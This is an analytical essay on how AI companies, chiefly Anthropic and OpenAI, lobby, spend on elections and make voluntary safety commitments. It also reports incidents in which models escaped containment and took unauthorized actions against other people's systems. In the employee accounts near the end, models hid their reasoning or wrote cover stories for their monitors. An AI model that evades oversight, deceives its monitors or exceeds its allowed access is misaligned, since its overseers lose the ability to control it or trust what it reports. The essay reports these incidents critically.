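In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the debate over SB 53, which Encode supported. The subpoena demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had taken Musk's side in a lawsuit against the company. Even if that was the only reason, dealing with a large company's lawyers leaves a small group less time to argue for a bill.

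Anthropic has supported state laws, but its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the RAISE Act might be too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The bill's duties applied only to large companies.

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the clearest sign of a company seeking protection from lawsuits. Wired reported in April 2026 that the bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, including mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a report costs little compared with the damages a developer could have avoided. Two months later, OpenAI proposed a federal plan that left developers liable for severe harms, so either it had changed its view or it was asking different legislatures for different things.

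### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

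The word "imminent" would make this power almost useless in case A, where the model that may be hiding its behaviour is still inside the company. The danger might be months away and the evidence is ambiguous, so a court would probably refuse to act.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators could have certified themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before Congress. Calvin said Anthropic's version left him "viscerally angry".

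Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a court involved, since a letter from the Commerce Department in June had led it to switch off two of its models within hours. But a bill can require a court's involvement without also requiring that the danger be imminent.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's June framework might look like as a bill. He added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that by circulating a bill, a company tells Congress what it will settle for.

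Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the draft is weak evidence of what Amodei personally wants, but better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for. Legislators deal with the lobbyists more often than with the essays.

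### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. Meta reported about $26 million. In the filings, companies list the bills and subjects they discussed but not what they asked for, so the filings can't show whether Anthropic spent its $3 million lobbying to strengthen rules or weaken them.

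Election spending is easier to interpret because the committees state their aims. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports candidates who favour light, national AI rules. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its main donors are a16z, the investment firm that published Andreessen's essay, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025. Meta set aside another $65 million for its own committees, which work mostly on state elections.

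Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First Action on the other side to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. That is about a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, but more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. OpenAI welcomed the same law when the governor signed it. The Brockmans donated to the group as individuals, and OpenAI doesn't control how its president spends his own money. Even so, a politician considering a similar bill would notice the attack on Bores more than OpenAI's welcome of the law. In November 2026 Brockman also signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence.

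The early results were mixed. In North Carolina's Democratic primary in March 2026, a committee linked to Public First backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. In Illinois that month, Leading the Future's Democratic arm backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Many of the advertisements did not mention AI, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks about regulating it. The spending may matter more as a warning to legislators who are never targeted.

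### Research on how industry influences AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, which means influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

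The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals ahead of others. Sacks and Andreessen fear the opposite, strict rules that keep out competitors. The companies' conduct so far fits the experts' worry better. The strict bill failed after most large developers opposed it, and according to the CSIS comparison, the laws that passed mostly match what the industry already did. But the 17 interviews record what experts believe, and can't show how different a law would have been without lobbying.

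In a 2025 investigation of how the EU's Code of Practice was developed, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that model developers had special workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had fewer ways to take part. They drew on interviews and lobbying papers.

Some of that access is hard to avoid, because the developers know most about their own models. That expertise also makes it hard to keep them from setting the agenda. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that the recent warnings draw attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Warnings about extinction can have this effect even if they are correct.

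### Pauses after the summer's escapes

By the start of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they had paused some work. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had paused training its most advanced models. OpenAI representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, after three incidents it disclosed in July, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and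 that product teams stopped developing new features.

These measures delayed products and research, but both companies acted only after their models had broken into other people's systems. A company worried only about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same. Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "Next time let's do it proactively".

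Anthropic also gave differing accounts of its own incidents. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it said they were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Elsewhere it said its Mythos 5 model had shown "motivated reasoning" by holding on to an early belief that it was in a simulation. The second account is more worrying and more useful to a regulator, who can't learn much from an incident the company has explained away.

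### Anthropic's measures in the autumn

Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company may extend the delay. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build the next one. It says neither step was a response to an incident.

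| Measure | Likely cost to the company | Who can check it | How easily the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Lost training time on its best models | Its own staff | It can restart training at any time |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Almost half of a three-month lead | Staff and embedded evaluators | It can't recover the lost time, but can start whenever it likes |
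| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About a week of progress for each new frontier model, if research runs at half speed during the wait | Evaluators who can see which models researchers use | By changing its own policy |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Little money, but a risk of leaks and embarrassment | The evaluators, if they are free to publish | By withdrawing their access |
| Anthropic's transfer of over 100 technical staff to safety and security | Slower work on new capabilities | Staff and evaluators | By moving people back |

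The six-week delay is probably the largest sacrifice of these. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But how much Anthropic loses depends on how it uses the time. It can use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, and if it has better data and methods by January, it may recover some of the six weeks.

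Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of 60 days, the low end of the range he wants in law. That gap makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to ignore any wait it adopts voluntarily.

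Outsiders can't yet confirm most of this. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. They are the best available check, provided they can see training schedules and publish what they find. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Altman promised to admit similar evaluators to OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Without a law, each company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement if their findings damage it.

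Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei described the delay. Other news may also have moved the price, but a measure is weaker evidence of sacrifice if shareholders welcome it than if they oppose it.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy that had set it apart from its rivals. The earlier version required Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety controls, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version dropped that requirement.

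Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats* reports that, under the new policy, the company promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to delay development, and only if its leaders acknowledged that it was ahead.

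Kaplan's reasoning matches the race described earlier, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so it supports the case for binding law. It also shows how little anyone can rely on a voluntary promise once keeping it would hurt the company, and that applies equally to the promises Anthropic made in the autumn.

Anthropic made the change openly, which counts in its favour. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary posted on 1 April, thanks the company for announcing the change in advance but says that it broke promises people had relied on, and so made later coordination between companies and governments harder.

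Anthropic now has a compliance framework, which it must publish and follow under SB 53, and a separate scaling policy, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* calls "our voluntary safety policy". Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. If that is right, California can't enforce the promises that matter most in case A, because Anthropic has kept them in the scaling policy, which the law doesn't cover. Amodei defends both the new scaling policy and the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

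### Warnings before and after the stock-market listing

Amodei published the first pacing essay on 12 September, three days after Coxon resigned. Anthropic filed to go public in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the second essay followed eleven days later.

Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules when they needed new capital. The timing fits that view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, which happened just before the first essay, were frightening enough that a company would have responded whether or not it was about to sell shares.

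Anthropic's listing documents offer some evidence both for and against the sincerity of its warnings. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its position on safety. A company that thought its warnings were pure advertising would have had less reason to call them a risk, although lawyers list almost every risk they can think of. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.

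### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed, helped to launch a statement against Anthropic the day before trading began. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

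The signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI. They include Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Others are the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and founders of companies that compete with Anthropic or prefer open models. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said they were united by alarm at a company that had come to see its own power as good for everyone.

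Much of the statement is accurate. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, circulated a weak bill, and is trying to stay at the frontier. But "quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced and its chief science officer explained to a magazine. These facts also don't settle whether a world without Anthropic would be safer, since OpenAI, Google and xAI would still be racing.

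Amodei had answered most of these charges in October, in a long public reply to Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and Calvin's nine complaints, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei said that some of the complaints were about ordinary business from before the call for pacing, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the leaked bill and the letter to Congress better.

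He also listed actions that had cost Anthropic money: working on SB 53, filtering aggressively against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model, supporting chip export controls and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. His basic defence is that a careful company has more influence on the others when it is at the frontier.

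That defence is difficult to test because it can justify almost any decision to continue. Anthropic can cite a delay as evidence of responsibility, and it can also defend pressing ahead as a way to keep the influence that makes its responsibility worthwhile. The defence would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it give up its lead. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to believing that.

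### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, describes employees' doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models. It draws on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable.

The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

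Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and readers can't judge how typical they are of thousands of employees. But these sources had little to gain from advertising, and their account is bad for companies that need customers to trust their products, so the public warnings are less likely to be a marketing exercise. The account is weaker evidence of the executives' motives, since staff may be sincerely frightened while their managers are mainly thinking about competition.

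One idea under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only what the models produce. The public would still be at risk if a model escaped, and rules that take effect at release would not apply to these models. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

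### Which motives fit which company

A wish to avoid stricter rules explains OpenAI's conduct better than a wish to keep out competitors through licensing. OpenAI has tended to support regulation in general terms, then oppose or weaken the bills that would have restricted it most, and it backed a limit on its own liability. If it had wanted licences to keep out competitors, it would have kept asking for them, but Altman called compulsory approval "disastrous" in 2025, and OpenAI's 2026 plan gives nobody the power to block a model.

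The September pause and the November proposal fit that pattern less neatly. Altman and Brockman may have become more frightened as their models improved, as Amodei says he did. Or they may have expected stricter laws after the elections and wanted to influence those laws. Both explanations are consistent with what OpenAI has done so far, and their predictions will differ only when Congress considers a numerical limit and a body to enforce it.

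The explanation that a company simply wants to avoid strict rules is less convincing for Anthropic. In 2025 it opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, although staying silent would have done it no harm and the ban would have removed the threat of state regulation for a decade. It has funded candidates who want stronger safeguards, and Amodei now wants federal law to leave states free to go further. The leaked bill is the main evidence that Anthropic does want to avoid strict rules.

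Anthropic may still be supporting regulation to raise its rivals' costs. It already did much of what SB 53 requires, and because it has tried a 14-day wait, a compulsory wait would disrupt it less than a company that had never tried one. But it has also supported exemptions for smaller developers and a limit that would bind the leading companies first, which are odd choices for a company trying to hold back challengers.

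Most of Anthropic's record, including the promise it withdrew in February and its demand for inspections in September, fits a race that no company wants to leave by itself. The race doesn't quite explain the six-week delay, which Anthropic took without waiting for anyone else. Real fear could explain the delay, and so could a lead large enough for Anthropic to spare six weeks.

Google is harder to judge because its lobbyists opposed SB 1047 and supported the ban on state laws, while Hassabis asked for tests that models would have to pass. Hassabis may be sincere, but his manifesto does not commit Google, and the company's lobbying is a better guide to what it will do when a bill reaches a vote.

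Meta mostly hasn't asked for strict rules, so its opposition to them can be explained without a hidden motive. Musk's support for SB 1047 went against xAI's immediate interest, but xAI later sued to stop Colorado's AI law and signed only part of the EU's Code. The rules xAI rejected dealt largely with discrimination, transparency and copyright, so Musk could consistently oppose them and still fear that AI will cause human extinction.

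Critics can accept that Anthropic is sincere and still think it is doing too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's proposals but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. By that standard, six weeks is a tiny delay, whatever the reason for it. A harder test will come if a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic's evaluators are still asking for more time.
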